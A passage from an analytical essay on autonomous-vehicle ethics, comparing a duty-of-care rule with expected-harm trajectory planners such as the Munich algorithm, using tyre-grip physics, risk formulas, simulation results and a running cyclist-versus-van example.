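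Gerdes's second argument is that the car can't make this calculation either. Nobody knows how the other people will react or what a particular impact will do to a body, so he calls the instant calculation "practically impossible" as well as ethically dubious. This is convincing when the likely harms are close, such as one pedestrian against two people in a car with good airbags, but much weaker when one alternative is hitting an empty van. The duty-of-care planner also has to predict what other people will do, to determine whether a swerve will bring someone inside the envelope, but it doesn't have to predict their injuries.

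Third, Gerdes predicts that courts would probably hold a manufacturer significantly liable if its car took one life to save five, because nothing in the social contract justifies doing so. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's page *self driving vehicles liability assignment in crashes and violations*, scholars are debating a "reasonable computer driver" standard, and some courts have imposed strict liability, which doesn't depend on carelessness. Legislatures have adopted neither. Under strict liability, a company couldn't avoid paying by showing that its car took reasonable care of everyone, so a duty of care would protect it less than Gerdes suggests.

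In Center for Auto Safety's *Part 1 with Philip Koopman and William H. Widen*, Widen says that Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, took the position that its vehicles owed other road users a duty of care. Koopman and Widen say an acceptably safe vehicle must pass all of several tests, one of which is that the computer does not drive negligently. Another is that the vehicles cause less harm overall than human drivers in comparable conditions, and a fleet could pass one of these two tests while failing the other.

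### What the tyres allow

Davnall also makes a physical argument for staying in the lane, based on how tyres grip. The part of a rolling tyre that touches the road is momentarily stationary relative to it, and surfaces grip each other better when they aren't sliding. Braking and steering share the limited grip available before the tyre starts to slide. Skidding into something side-on is especially dangerous. Davnall reports that in a crash that changes the car's speed by 30 mph, 3% of drivers die if the impact is frontal and 25% if it is from the side.

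Braking and steering forces act at right angles, so they don't add up like two bills. If $a_x$ is the braking deceleration and $a_y$ the sideways acceleration, the limit is roughly

$$a_x^2 + a_y^2 \le a_{\max}^2$$

With $a_{\max}$ at 8 m/s², a car that uses 4 m/s² for steering still has 6.9 m/s² for braking, or 87% of the maximum. In the running example, after the reaction time, the car has 9.83 m left before it reaches the cyclist:

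| Use of grip | Forward speed at the cyclist | Sideways movement |
|---|---|---|
| All braking | 21 km/h | 0 m |
| 4 m/s² steering, the rest braking | 27 km/h | 1.7 m |
| All steering | 50 km/h | 2.0 m |

Using all the grip to steer is a poor choice, because it moves the car only 30 cm further sideways than the mixed manoeuvre and leaves it travelling at the full 50 km/h. Davnall quotes research that found a pedestrian hit at that speed is more than five times as likely to die as one hit at 30 km/h. But the mixed manoeuvre looks better than Davnall's account suggests, since it moves the car nearly as far and gives up only 6 km/h of braking.

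The table overstates what steering and braking can do, because it assumes that both take full effect at once. If the tyres took another 0.2 s to develop any force, steering alone would move the car only about 1 m sideways, and braking alone would still leave it travelling at 32 km/h.

Whether steering can avoid a collision altogether depends heavily on speed. At speed $v$ and acceleration $a$, a car needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop and about $v\sqrt{2y/a}$ to move sideways by $y$. Stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, while the distance needed to sidestep grows only in proportion to it. For a 2 m sidestep at 8 m/s², the two are equal at about 41 km/h. At 30 km/h, stopping takes 4.3 m and the sidestep 5.9 m. At 100 km/h, stopping takes 48 m and the sidestep about 20 m. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) likewise describes braking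 as generally the more feasible way to avoid a collision at low speeds and steering at high speeds. Human drivers also tend to swerve into the next lane when they have a workable escape route.

Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a truck blocking the road at a T-junction, with 1,165 combinations of speed and time to collision on a dry surface. Steering avoided the truck in 81% of them and braking alone in 45%. Steering always avoided the collision when more than 1.3 s remained. No strategy avoided more than 27% of the collisions when 0.7 s or less remained. In the cyclist example, 0.71 s remains after the car has reacted, just above that threshold.

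Arab and colleagues report that braking avoided no collisions above about 56 km/h, which looks doubtful. By their own formula, a car at 72 km/h can stop if it has slightly more than a second, and their tests allowed up to 2.95 s. Steering's advantage over braking may therefore be smaller than the reported 81% against 45%. The simulated car also had free space to steer into. In a handful of runs where the gap was too narrow for the car, steering never worked.

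A car may also fail to find a path in time. In *Dodging the Moose*, Gharavi, Baldi and colleagues (2026) tested automated swerves in a real electric car at 18 to 25 km/h. When the obstacle was 1.4 s away and clearing it required almost the maximum possible steering, the standard optimising planner found no workable path in time. The car got past because the researchers had added a simple stored manoeuvre, steering as hard as possible. Their onboard computer was modest, so a robotaxi might do better, but the result supports deciding in advance what the car does in an emergency.

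Davnall's argument covers only cases where swerving would also end in a collision, so none of this contradicts it. If the space beside the car is empty, swerving can be the better choice, and the duty-of-care rule allows it.

### The cyclist, the oncoming car and the van

Under this rule the car takes option A and brakes in its lane. It may also steer within the lane, which could turn a direct hit into a glancing one if the cyclist is standing to one side.

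The rule bars option B, because steering left brings the oncoming driver inside the duty-of-care envelope, with a 30% chance of a crash. It makes no difference that B has fewer expected collisions than A. If the oncoming lane were empty, the car could cross the line, much as the Texas court said a human driver may.

Option C is harder to settle. The principles mention only duties to road users, and nobody is in the van. But the duty-of-care distance applies to any "road user/object", and D'Amato and colleagues conclude that a car facing one imminent collision will not intentionally create another to avoid the first. They count every collision as harm, regardless of severity, so they rule out hitting an empty van just as they rule out a head-on crash. As written, the rule bars C, so the car hits the cyclist to avoid damaging a stranger's van.

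That is hard to accept, and the law doesn't seem to require it. Florida's version of necessity requires the harm avoided to outweigh the harm caused. A human driver who scraped an empty van to spare a cyclist would have a strong case. Gerdes and Thornton's three ranked rules from 2016 would also allow C, because they put pedestrians and cyclists above vehicles and objects. They would even allow hitting the oncoming car to spare the cyclist, which the later rule forbids.

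In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen describes a driver who must either risk permanently damaging a cyclist's arm or cause a rockslide that will crush a thousand empty parked cars. Kauppinen says the driver should cause the rockslide, because no number of damaged cars adds up to a claim that competes with a serious injury. The duty-of-care rule would be consistent with this if it made an exception for empty property. The planner would then have to be confident that the van was empty and treat hitting a van as less bad than hitting a person, but it still wouldn't compare one person's injury with another's.

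The car's own occupant is a separate matter. Goodall (2014), in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, asks whether an automated car should expose its passengers to a small risk to protect others from an equal or greater one. Gerdes finds it unpalatable for a car to sacrifice its passengers to save a larger number of people, but option C exposes the occupant to far less, a harm of only 0.02. Hard braking also puts the occupant at some risk of being hit from behind, and nobody proposes to ban it for that reason. Kauppinen goes further and argues that by default the higher chance of harm should fall on the car's user rather than on an innocent outsider, because the user chose to put a fast and heavy machine on the road.

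### Deciding by who created the danger

Gerdes says the car should resolve a conflict with "the person who created it". In the running example, that could be the cyclist, who came out between parked vans without looking. It could also be the car, which would have stopped in time if it had been travelling 4 km/h slower. The planner has less than a second to decide which of them created the conflict, a decision that might take a police investigator weeks.

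The engineering version of the rule avoids this problem better than the interview suggests. An imminent hazard is anyone or anything breaching the envelope, including a falling object, an animal or a person endangered by the car's own mistake. The planner can identify the hazard from positions and speeds without determining who is at fault.

Some philosophers think fault should count for more. Kauppinen imagines three students who race home from a party and jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver can avoid them only by steering onto the footpath, where a man is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks it would be wrong to endanger the man to save the three students, because they created the danger and he did nothing to cause it. A planner could reflect this by discounting harm to whoever caused the conflict. But Kauppinen concedes that people judge responsibility better than software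 does, and treats this as a reason to limit automated driving where vehicles have to mix with many people.

Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, also rejects swerves that endanger others but doesn't want the car to judge fault. A child who runs into the road isn't responsible in the way an adult is, and a car may not be able to tell a child from an adult. It also can't easily tell someone who stepped off the kerb from someone who was pushed or blown off it by the wind. Lawlor relies instead on safe spaces, such as pavements, crossings and traffic islands, which should stay safe even if driving into one would save more lives.

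In Lawlor's main example, a woman judges a gap in the traffic correctly and gets clear of the car's lane, but five friends follow her too late. If the car swerves to save the five, it kills the woman, who would have been safe if nobody had followed her. Lawlor argues that cars programmed to swerve in such cases give careless people the power to endanger others. Because the woman is still on the road, Lawlor has to extend the idea of a safe space to cover anyone who is somewhere they are allowed to be. That brings back some judgement about conduct, but a car can check the road layout and right of way more easily than it can infer people's intentions.

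A duty of care to each person is a better foundation for Gerdes's rule than fault. A four-year-old chasing a ball doesn't deserve to bear the risk. The car has a duty to the child to brake and steer as much as it can, but it shouldn't swerve into a cyclist in the next lane, because the cyclist has a claim not to be sacrificed to save someone else. The child's innocence makes the result harder to bear, but it doesn't weaken that claim. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving took a similar view when it barred sacrificing uninvolved people.

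The most serious difficulty is that following the rule could mean accepting a very large harm to avoid imposing a very small risk. Suppose five children run into the road, and the car can miss them all by crossing into a lane where an approaching van has a one-in-a-thousand chance of clipping it. If the van is inside the duty-of-care envelope, the car must stay in its lane and hit the children. D'Amato and colleagues admit that their principles don't guarantee the best outcome, but they think it's more important that the public can trust the car to respect everyone's rights.

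They could also reply that a well-designed envelope would leave out the van, since reasonable care has never required eliminating all risk to others. That would save the children, but only because an engineer had decided that one in a thousand was an acceptable risk to impose on the van's driver. Kauppinen, who gives rights a central place, still allows that it may be permissible to harm an innocent person to avert a catastrophe. The ban on option B doesn't depend on such fine judgements about acceptable risk, because no court would consider a 30% chance of a head-on crash consistent with reasonable care.

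## The case for putting expected harm in the objective

An engineer who accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of clipping a van to spare five children has roughly weighed a probability against an injury. Supporters of expected harm want the planner to do this with explicit numbers. They argue that people try to prevent collisions mostly because collisions hurt people, so the number of collisions is only a stand-in for injury. It is a good stand-in when a clear path exists, but it fails when every path carries some chance of contact. This is why a planner that counted collisions chose the oncoming lane over an empty van.

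Expected harm, or risk, is probability times harm. If the worst possible harm is scored as 1, a 1% chance of it has a risk of 0.01, the same as a 50% chance of a harm of 0.02. Supporters of this approach disagree about whether a planner should treat those two as equal.

### Risk in ordinary driving

Risk is present long before any emergency. Noah Goodall, the engineer who devised the case of the two motorcyclists, worries in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) that the trolley problem could marginalise the field if the public came to see it as the only ethical question about these cars. The paper proposes risk management as an alternative and gives examples in which nobody knows for certain who will crash. Goodall had predicted in 2014 that automated cars would assess their changing risk as they drove and decide how much to allow themselves and other people.

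*An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) describes a car driving between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving right raises the risk to the cyclist, while moving left raises the risk to the car's own occupants, because the truck is much heavier than the car. A collision is unlikely in either position, but the car has to be somewhere in the lane. A planner that minimised only the probability of contact would treat brushing the cyclist and brushing the truck as equally bad.

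Manufacturers have a reason to give their passengers' safety too much weight. Geisslinger cites research in which people agreed that automated cars should minimise everyone's risk but preferred cars that put their own safety first. A company that gave its customers what they preferred might position its cars a few centimetres closer to cyclists. Over millions of journeys, that could injure many people without any car facing anything like a trolley problem.

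### How the Munich planner works

The most fully worked-out version of this position is *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp of the Technical University of Munich, who also published their code. Ten times a second, their planner goes through four steps:

1. It generates candidate paths for the next two seconds by combining different sideways positions with different target speeds, and calculates a risk for each road user on each path.
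2. It sorts the paths into four validity levels. The best level holds the valid paths. Below it come paths that exceed a set risk limit, then paths with a planned collision, then paths the car could not physically follow.
3. It takes the highest level that has any paths in it and scores those paths with a cost function.
4. It follows the path with the lowest cost until the next cycle.

The levels mean that the planner always has something to drive, even when every option is bad.

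#### Probability and harm

A neural network predicts where each other road user will be at every tenth of a second, giving a most likely position and a bell-shaped spread of probability around it. The planner adds up the probability that falls within its own car's outline to get the collision probability $p$. $p$ accounts for uncertainty about what other people will do, but not for the chance that the sensors have missed someone or located them wrongly.

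The harm estimate begins with how suddenly a collision would change each party's speed. For road user A, colliding with B, the change is

$$\Delta v_A = v_{\text{rel}} \cdot \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}, \qquad v_{\text{rel}}^2 = v_A^2 - 2v_Av_B\cos\alpha + v_B^2$$

where $m$ is mass, $v$ is speed and $\alpha$ is the angle between their directions of travel. The speed of one relative to the other is $v_{\text{rel}}$, and the fraction gives the larger share of the change to whoever is lighter. Suppose a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, at the 21 km/h of the running example. The cyclist's speed changes by about 20 km/h and the car's by a little over 1 km/h.

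A second formula turns the change of speed into harm:

$$H = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c_0 - c_1\Delta v - c_{\text{area}}}}$$

This is a logistic curve, which rises in an S shape from near 0 to near 1. The constants $c_0$ and $c_1$ set its position and steepness, and $c_{\text{area}}$ adjusts for which part of a vehicle is hit. The researchers fitted the constants to American crash records separately for people inside vehicles and people without that protection, so the same change of speed gives a higher harm for a cyclist than for a driver. The model ignores damage to property and personal characteristics such as age and sex, in keeping with the law and ethics guidelines in many countries.

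In the fitted model, a side impact looked worse on the driver's side of a car than on the passenger's, because the driver's seat always has someone in it and the passenger seat often doesn't. The researchers made the model symmetrical because the planner has no information about which seats are occupied.

$H$ is the probability that someone suffers an injury of grade 3 or above on a standard medical scale, which includes serious and fatal injuries. The researchers deliberately avoided deciding whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. But this threshold still involves a judgment about severity, since two collisions with the same chance of such an injury get the same score even if one is more likely to kill.

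For each person, the planner multiplies $p$ by $H$ at every moment along the path and keeps the highest value as that person's risk, $R$. It doesn't add the values up, because successive moments of one near miss are not separate chances of being hit.

#### Maximum acceptable risk

The limit in the second step is the maximum acceptable risk, $R_{\max}$, which the planner may exceed only when no path stays within it. The researchers compare it to a speed limit, since governments already decide how much danger to accept in exchange for mobility when they set one.

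Geisslinger shows the effect with a car stuck behind a slow scooter on a country road with oncoming trucks. Without a limit, the car overtakes because the penalty for travelling so slowly eventually outweighs the penalty for risk, as can happen with any finite penalty. With $R_{\max}$ set to one in ten million, the planner rejects the overtaking paths and the car stays behind the scooter, even without a rule about scooters or following distances. But if the car plans only one second ahead instead of two, it can start to overtake before it has calculated how dangerous that is.

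When no valid path is left, the planner also drops comfort and progress from the cost function and compares the paths on risk alone.

#### Sharing out the risk

With $N$ road users, the risk part of the cost function is

$$J_{\text{risk}} = \frac{w_B}{N}\sum_{i}(1 - r_i)R_i \;+\; w_E\,\frac{\sum_{i<j}|R_i - R_j|}{N(N-1)/2} \;+\; w_M\left[\max_i H_i\right]^{\gamma}$$

The weights $w_B$, $w_E$ and $w_M$ set how much each principle counts. Leaving $r_i$ aside, the first term is the average risk, which is lowest when the total is lowest. This is the utilitarian part, which the researchers call the Bayes principle. The next term is the average difference in risk between any two people, so it penalises paths that put much more risk on one person than another. The last term depends only on the greatest harm anyone could suffer in a possible collision, however unlikely that collision is. It comes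 from the philosopher John Rawls's idea of giving priority to the worst-off. The exponent $\gamma$, which is at least 1, shrinks this term so that it doesn't outweigh the other two, which are multiplied by small probabilities.

Geisslinger uses an invented case against each principle to argue for combining them:

- Minimising total risk alone gives one person a 50% chance of the worst harm, when it could have given two people a 50% chance of a harm of 0.6 each.
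- Equality alone chooses certain maximum harm for two people over a 10% chance of a harm of 0.1 for one of them.
- Priority for the worst-off alone chooses certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5 over a 50% chance of maximum harm for each person.

The second choice is absurd. The third is easier to defend, and plenty of people might make it themselves.

The remaining symbol, $r_i$, is a discount for responsibility. It is at least 0 and always less than 1, and the more responsible someone is for the danger, the less their risk counts in the average. The planner determines responsibility partly from reachable sets, which the safety layer of Pek and colleagues also uses. If a possible collision lies outside someone's reachable set, that person would have to break a rule to be there. Drivers' risk is always discounted slightly, because heavy vehicles bring most of the danger to the road. A driver who runs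 into the car ahead also bears responsibility, because that driver had more room to prevent the collision.

The discount is partly meant to discourage pedestrians from stepping out in front of automated cars because they know the cars will stop. Geisslinger admits the idea is dangerous. If the discount could grow larger than the risk it applied to, the car would improve its objective value by endangering whoever had broken the rules. Tying the discount to $w_B$ and keeping it below 1 is meant to prevent this. Nobody has yet decided how large the discount should be for, say, running a red light.

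### What happened in simulation

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp ran their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others written by hand to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, whose cost function left out risk. The other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car. Responsibility means little when only one party can avoid a crash, so the researchers left that term out and gave the other three equal weights.

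Most of the calculated risks were close to zero, so the researchers looked at the 100 highest for each planner and each group of road users. The standard planner produced the highest risks for everyone. The researchers' "ethical" planner put the car's occupants at about the same risk as the selfish planner did, but put other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, at much lower risk. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than people in cars because the same collision hurts them more.

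Geisslinger later replaced the equal weights with ones from an online survey. In each of nine questions, participants chose between two options that exposed two strangers to different probabilities and amounts of harm. They did not know which stranger they might be, a condition borrowed from Rawls, who thought people choose fair rules when they don't know their own place in society. Averaged over 247 usable responses, the weights were 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst-off. Most respondents were young men in Germany, so the weights are weak evidence of what the general public would choose. The three principles could reproduce all nine answers for about 81% of respondents, compared with 7% for random answers.

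With these weights, the collisions in the 2,000 scenarios caused the following total harm. The column for people in other vehicles is Geisslinger's total for third parties minus the harm to vulnerable road users.

| Planner | Car's own occupants | Vulnerable road users | People in other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
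| Ethical | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |

The ethical planner cut harm to vulnerable road users by more than half compared with the selfish planner. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from them to the automated car, but harm to the car's own occupants rose by only 0.51, while harm to people in other vehicles rose by 1.07, about twice as much. That may still be a good trade, although more of the added harm falls on bystanders than on the person who chose to ride in the car.

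Minimising total risk alone was the simplest formula and did best overall. It caused slightly less harm than the full combination, with almost the same result for vulnerable road users. A planner that only gave priority to the worst-off did nearly as badly as one that ignored risk, and it hurt pedestrians and cyclists more than the selfish planner did. Its rule ignores probability, so it can send the car into a likely collision to avoid a slightly worse one that will almost certainly never happen.

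Most of the reduction in harm came from considering risk at all. Even the selfish planner caused little more than half the harm of the standard one, and the ethical planner improved on the selfish one by only 2%. None of the six planners minimised the probability of collision without estimating harm. Resolving the dispute requires that comparison, because without it we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the harm model and how much from accounting for uncertainty.

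Setting the risk limit $R_{\max}$ to one in 100,000 also reduced the ethical planner's total harm, from 15.21 to 12.00. A limit ten times stricter raised it to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes the increase to the simulated traffic, where a car that slows down to be careful may be hit from behind by a driver who never brakes.

Wei and Wang (2023), in *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network*, ran the original planner on 2,000 scenarios from the same collection and got a total harm of 22.35, nearly 50% higher than Geisslinger's figure. The planner reached its destination in 71% of the scenarios. They then added another penalty for high total risk and improved the prediction network. Total harm fell to 18.16, but harm to vulnerable road users rose from 3.11 to 3.45. They suspect that the added penalty caused this rise, though they had also changed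 the prediction network. These totals clearly depend a lot on settings, so small differences between planners don't mean much. The scenarios are also much harder than normal driving. Winning entries in a 2023 competition based on the same collection solved between 36% and 50% of them.

Other kinds of software can also use the formula. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses the same three terms for software that learns by trial and error. It treats all road users equally, but a designer could give extra weight to risks to pedestrians and cyclists.

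### The cyclist again

Multiplying each probability in the running example by its harm gives the risk to each person. The responsibility discount is zero here.

| Option | Cyclist | Car's occupant | Oncoming driver | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Brake in lane | 0.090 | 0 | 0 | 0.030 |
| B. Oncoming lane | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.033 |
| C. Empty van | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.008 |

A planner that minimises total risk chooses C. The collision-only planner ranked C last because hitting the van was certain, but a certain collision that barely hurts anyone adds very little risk. The estimates could be quite wrong without changing the result, since the harm to the car's occupant would have to be more than four times as high before braking became the better option.

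The choice between A and B is far more troubling. If the van weren't there and the chance of a head-on crash were 26% instead of 30%, the total risk in B would be just below that in A. The planner would then steer into the oncoming lane and endanger a driver who had nothing to do with the cyclist. Gerdes objects to this, and minimising total risk gives that driver no special protection.

Adding the other two terms at equal weight changes the result for the cyclist:

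| Option | Average risk | Average difference | Worst harm | Cost with $\gamma = 1$ | Cost with $\gamma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Brake in lane | 0.030 | 0.060 | 0.10 | 0.190 | 0.100 |
| B. Oncoming lane | 0.033 | 0.023 | 0.20 | 0.257 | 0.097 |
| C. Empty van | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.20 | 0.221 | 0.061 |

With an exponent of 1, the car brakes and probably hits the cyclist. The worst-off term causes this, since equality favours C too. If the swerve towards the van fails, the car hits the cyclist at a higher speed, with a harm of 0.20 instead of 0.10. The chance of that is only 2%, but the worst-off term doesn't include probability, so the planner chooses a 90% risk of the lesser injury over a 2% risk of the greater one. The term is meant to protect the worst-off person, who is the cyclist in both cases and would surely prefer the 2% risk.

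An exponent of 2 turns harms of 0.20 and 0.10 into 0.04 and 0.01. The worst-off term now favours braking by only 0.03, too little to outweigh the other two terms, so the car steers into the van. The result changes at an exponent of about 1.36. Using the survey weights instead of equal weights gives the same pattern, with A chosen at an exponent of 1 and C at 2. The designers introduced the exponent to bring one term into the same range as the others, but it also determines whether the car hits the cyclist.

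Bystanders can also change the result, because the first two terms are averages over everyone the car detects and the worst-off term isn't. With an exponent of 2, adding four pedestrians on the pavement, in no danger from any of the options, dilutes the averages enough that the planner goes back to braking (0.0486 against 0.0499). The researchers divided by the number of road users so that the result would not depend on how many were present, but this only works if every term scales in the same way.

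A discount for responsibility could also have this effect on a planner that minimises only total risk. If the planner classed the cyclist as responsible for coming out between the vans and applied a discount above about 0.77, it would brake and hit the cyclist rather than expose its own occupant to a harm of 0.02.

All these calculations assume that the three options are on the same validity level. All three options far exceed any sensible risk limit, but a planned collision puts a path on a lower level than excessive risk does, and options A and C involve likely or certain collisions. If the planner's most likely prediction is that the oncoming driver gets out of the way, B could be the only option on the higher level, and the car would take it without comparing harms. This shows how a planner built to minimise harm can still contain a collision-only rule, but it is not an argument against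 expected harm, because the designers could avoid the problem by merging the two levels.

### Whose view of the risk

A car could calculate everyone's risk from only its own point of view. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada et al., 2026) compares three ways of scoring risk. An egoistic cost counts the risk to the automated car as the car estimates it. An altruistic cost counts the risk to each of the other road users from their point of view, including how unsure they are about what the car will do next. The collective cost is the average of the two.

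The difference matters when an automated car overtakes through another driver's blind spot. It has a clear view and may rate the manoeuvre as safe, but the other driver doesn't know the car is there.

Tolksdorf and colleagues ran 683 simulated scenarios of turning at a junction, merging and motorway driving. Compared with the egoistic cost, the collective one reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. The altruistic cost had the worst overall result, putting the car itself in considerable danger without consistently making other people much safer than the collective cost did. With the collective cost, the car also merged into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its path well, and waited for a larger gap when they could not.

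Given the plain risks in the running example, an egoistic planner would brake and hit the cyclist, because that option carries no risk for its own occupant. The duty-of-care rule requires the same action, but for a much more defensible reason. Altruistic and collective planners would both choose the van.

These percentages come from the planner's own risk formula, so they measure how well it optimised its objective, not how many people it would have injured. The researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand at three levels because few models can estimate it. As in the Munich tests, the simulated drivers didn't react to the car, so whether they had noticed it didn't affect whether it hit them. On a real road, a driver who has seen the car can brake.

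Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that the Munich planner treats risk as the same for both sides of a collision. This criticism is fair about uncertainty, because the planner uses one collision probability for both parties, but not about harm. The Munich formulas account for mass and for whether a person is inside a vehicle, so they assign very different harms to a car occupant and a cyclist in the same collision.

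### Do the principles belong together?

Nature Machine Intelligence, which had published the Munich planner, also published Kirchmair and Paulo's critique of it, *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo object that the planner takes some of its ethical principles out of context, and that the principles directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

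The worst-off term is vulnerable to the first objection. Rawls was discussing how to choose a society's basic institutions, and one of his reasons for focusing on the worst outcome was that people choosing from behind a veil of ignorance have no reliable probabilities to work with. That reason for ignoring probabilities doesn't apply to a planner that has just calculated a 2% chance of hitting the cyclist.

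The planner's designers seem not to have published a reply, but Geisslinger would hardly deny the second objection. The dissertation's three invented cases all depend on conflicts between the principles, and those conflicts are the reason for using more than one. Geisslinger presents the framework as a first proposal for others to improve, and the original paper leaves the final weights to society. This is a reasonable answer as long as every setting within the permitted range gives defensible results.

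Some settings of the weights can favor putting a person in danger even when nobody benefits. Suppose two people each face a risk of 0.09 and a third faces none. At equal weights, the first two terms add up to 0.120. If the car raises the third person's risk to 0.05 without helping anyone, the total falls to 0.103 because the risks are now more equal. As long as the worst possible harm stays the same, the planner selects the option that endangers the third person. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality, and here it follows directly from the formula.

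The problem disappears if the weight on equality is less than half the weight on total risk, as it is with the survey weights. But it comes back when the planner discounts someone's risk because of their responsibility. With the survey weights and a discount above about 0.55, the car can lower its cost by adding to that person's risk when everyone else faces more risk. The safeguard that ties the discount to $w_B$ doesn't prevent this, because the incentive comes from the equality term. A designer could leave out both equality and the discount, and minimise total risk under a strict limit on the risk the car may impose on any one person. That would keep most of what worked in the simulations and give the oncoming driver in option B some of the protection that Gerdes wants.

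## The objection that every control design already trades lives

A company can leave injury out of its planner, but its cars will still pass cyclists at some distance, follow other vehicles at some gap and approach hidden crossings at some speed. Each of those settings puts some people at more risk and others at less. The objection is that a planner with no harm term trades lives just as much as a planner that has one. Leaving the term out only makes the trade harder to see, because the weight given to each person's risk isn't written anywhere in the code.

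### Small settings in large fleets

In *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019) use the example of the bull bar, a rigid metal frame that some drivers fit to the front of a vehicle. It protects the vehicle but makes a collision worse for a pedestrian. Drivers who fit one don't choose a victim, but when enough of them do it, pedestrians suffer a larger share of the injuries. Software settings can shift injuries in the same way. A setting that almost certainly hurts nobody on one journey will, over hundreds of millions of journeys, change how many people die and which kinds of road user they are. This is the statistical trolley problem, and it arises even if no car ever has to choose between two people.

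Lane position is an example. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* describes a 2014 Google patent in which a car in the middle lane of a freeway is between a large truck and a small car. To keep overall danger low, it moves away from the truck and towards the small car. Over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, and nobody would have asked either group. Chris Urmson, one of the patent's two inventors, said that Google's cars could not judge one person's worth against another's. That may well be true, since the car in the patent responds only to the vehicles, but the people in the small car would still face the extra risk.

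Following distance has a similar effect. Goodall points out that a car might leave a longer gap behind heavy vehicles because they do more damage in a crash. It would then crash more often into small, cheap cars, whose owners may have lower incomes. Even a device with no planner can shift risk from some people to others. According to Stanford CIS, antilock brakes without electronic stability control make fatal collisions less likely for people outside the vehicle and may make them more likely for people inside.

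In *Never Mind the Trolley*, Himmelreich (2018) explains why such settings matter more in automated cars. A person slows down by feel when approaching a crossing with a poor view, but an engineer has to specify how much the car slows. One person's driving habits also have little effect on the total number of deaths, whereas a fleet's settings apply at every crossing it uses. Copying human drivers doesn't avoid the choice, because studies Himmelreich cites found that drivers' willingness to yield varied with pedestrians' age, race and income. American courts base damages partly on the income a victim's dependants lose, so a manufacturer could limit its liability by having its cars drive more carefully in rich districts than in poor ones. This incentive is a reason to check whether companies do this, but it isn't evidence that any do.

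Some of the engineering choices that Roff wants people to examine look purely technical. For example, software that learns from rewards usually discounts future rewards and penalties. If it discounts by 5% every tenth of a second, a collision penalty of 1,000 points five seconds ahead counts as only 77 points, and a small gain in comfort may outweigh it.

Bonnefon and colleagues call a car that only tries to avoid crashes an "implicit ethical agent" and say that it is "dumbfounded" when every path is likely to hurt someone. This understates the problem, because in the running example a planner that counts collisions steers into the oncoming lane instead of freezing.

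"Trade" can also be too generous a word, because it implies that someone becomes safer. In the Munich simulations in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm*, ignoring risk left everyone worse off, so some of the risk a planner creates by ignoring harm makes no one safer.

### What 1.8 seconds is worth

We can sometimes work out what a planner pays for safety by watching what it does. Suppose a car is about to drive past 100 m of parked vans. At 50 km/h this takes 7.2 s, and at 40 km/h it takes 9.0 s. If the passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, slowing down costs one cent:

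$$1.8\ \text{s} \times \frac{\$20}{3600\ \text{s}} = \$0.01$$

Suppose also that slowing down cuts the chance of a death by one in a billion. A planner that stays at 50 km/h gives up that reduction to save a cent, so it behaves as if the value of a life, $V$, were

$$V < \frac{\$0.01}{10^{-9}} = \$10 \text{ million}$$

The engineers may never have thought about $V$, and the number appears nowhere in the software. An outsider can still calculate it from the speed at which the car drives.

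Governments use such a number openly. The value of a statistical life is the amount people will pay for small reductions in risk, scaled up to one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, the value is $14.2 million. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently uses that figure for analyses with a base year of 2025. At that value, the reduction in risk is worth 1.4 cents, and the car should slow down.

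The department also puts a price on time. Goodall quotes its 2015 figures of $13.30 per person per hour and $9.4 million per life, which make one death equivalent to about 707,000 hours of delay, or 81 years. Many people find this comparison offensive, but designers still need some basis for choosing a vehicle's speed.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours, which is two per billion trips along an average 100 m of road at 50 km/h. Slowing down would have to prevent half of those accidents to cut the risk by one in a billion, which is plausible beside parked vans but not on an empty road with a clear view. If the car also delays two other people, the cost rises to three cents, and a planner that doesn't slow down could be consistent with a value of life of up to $30 million, well above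 the official figure.

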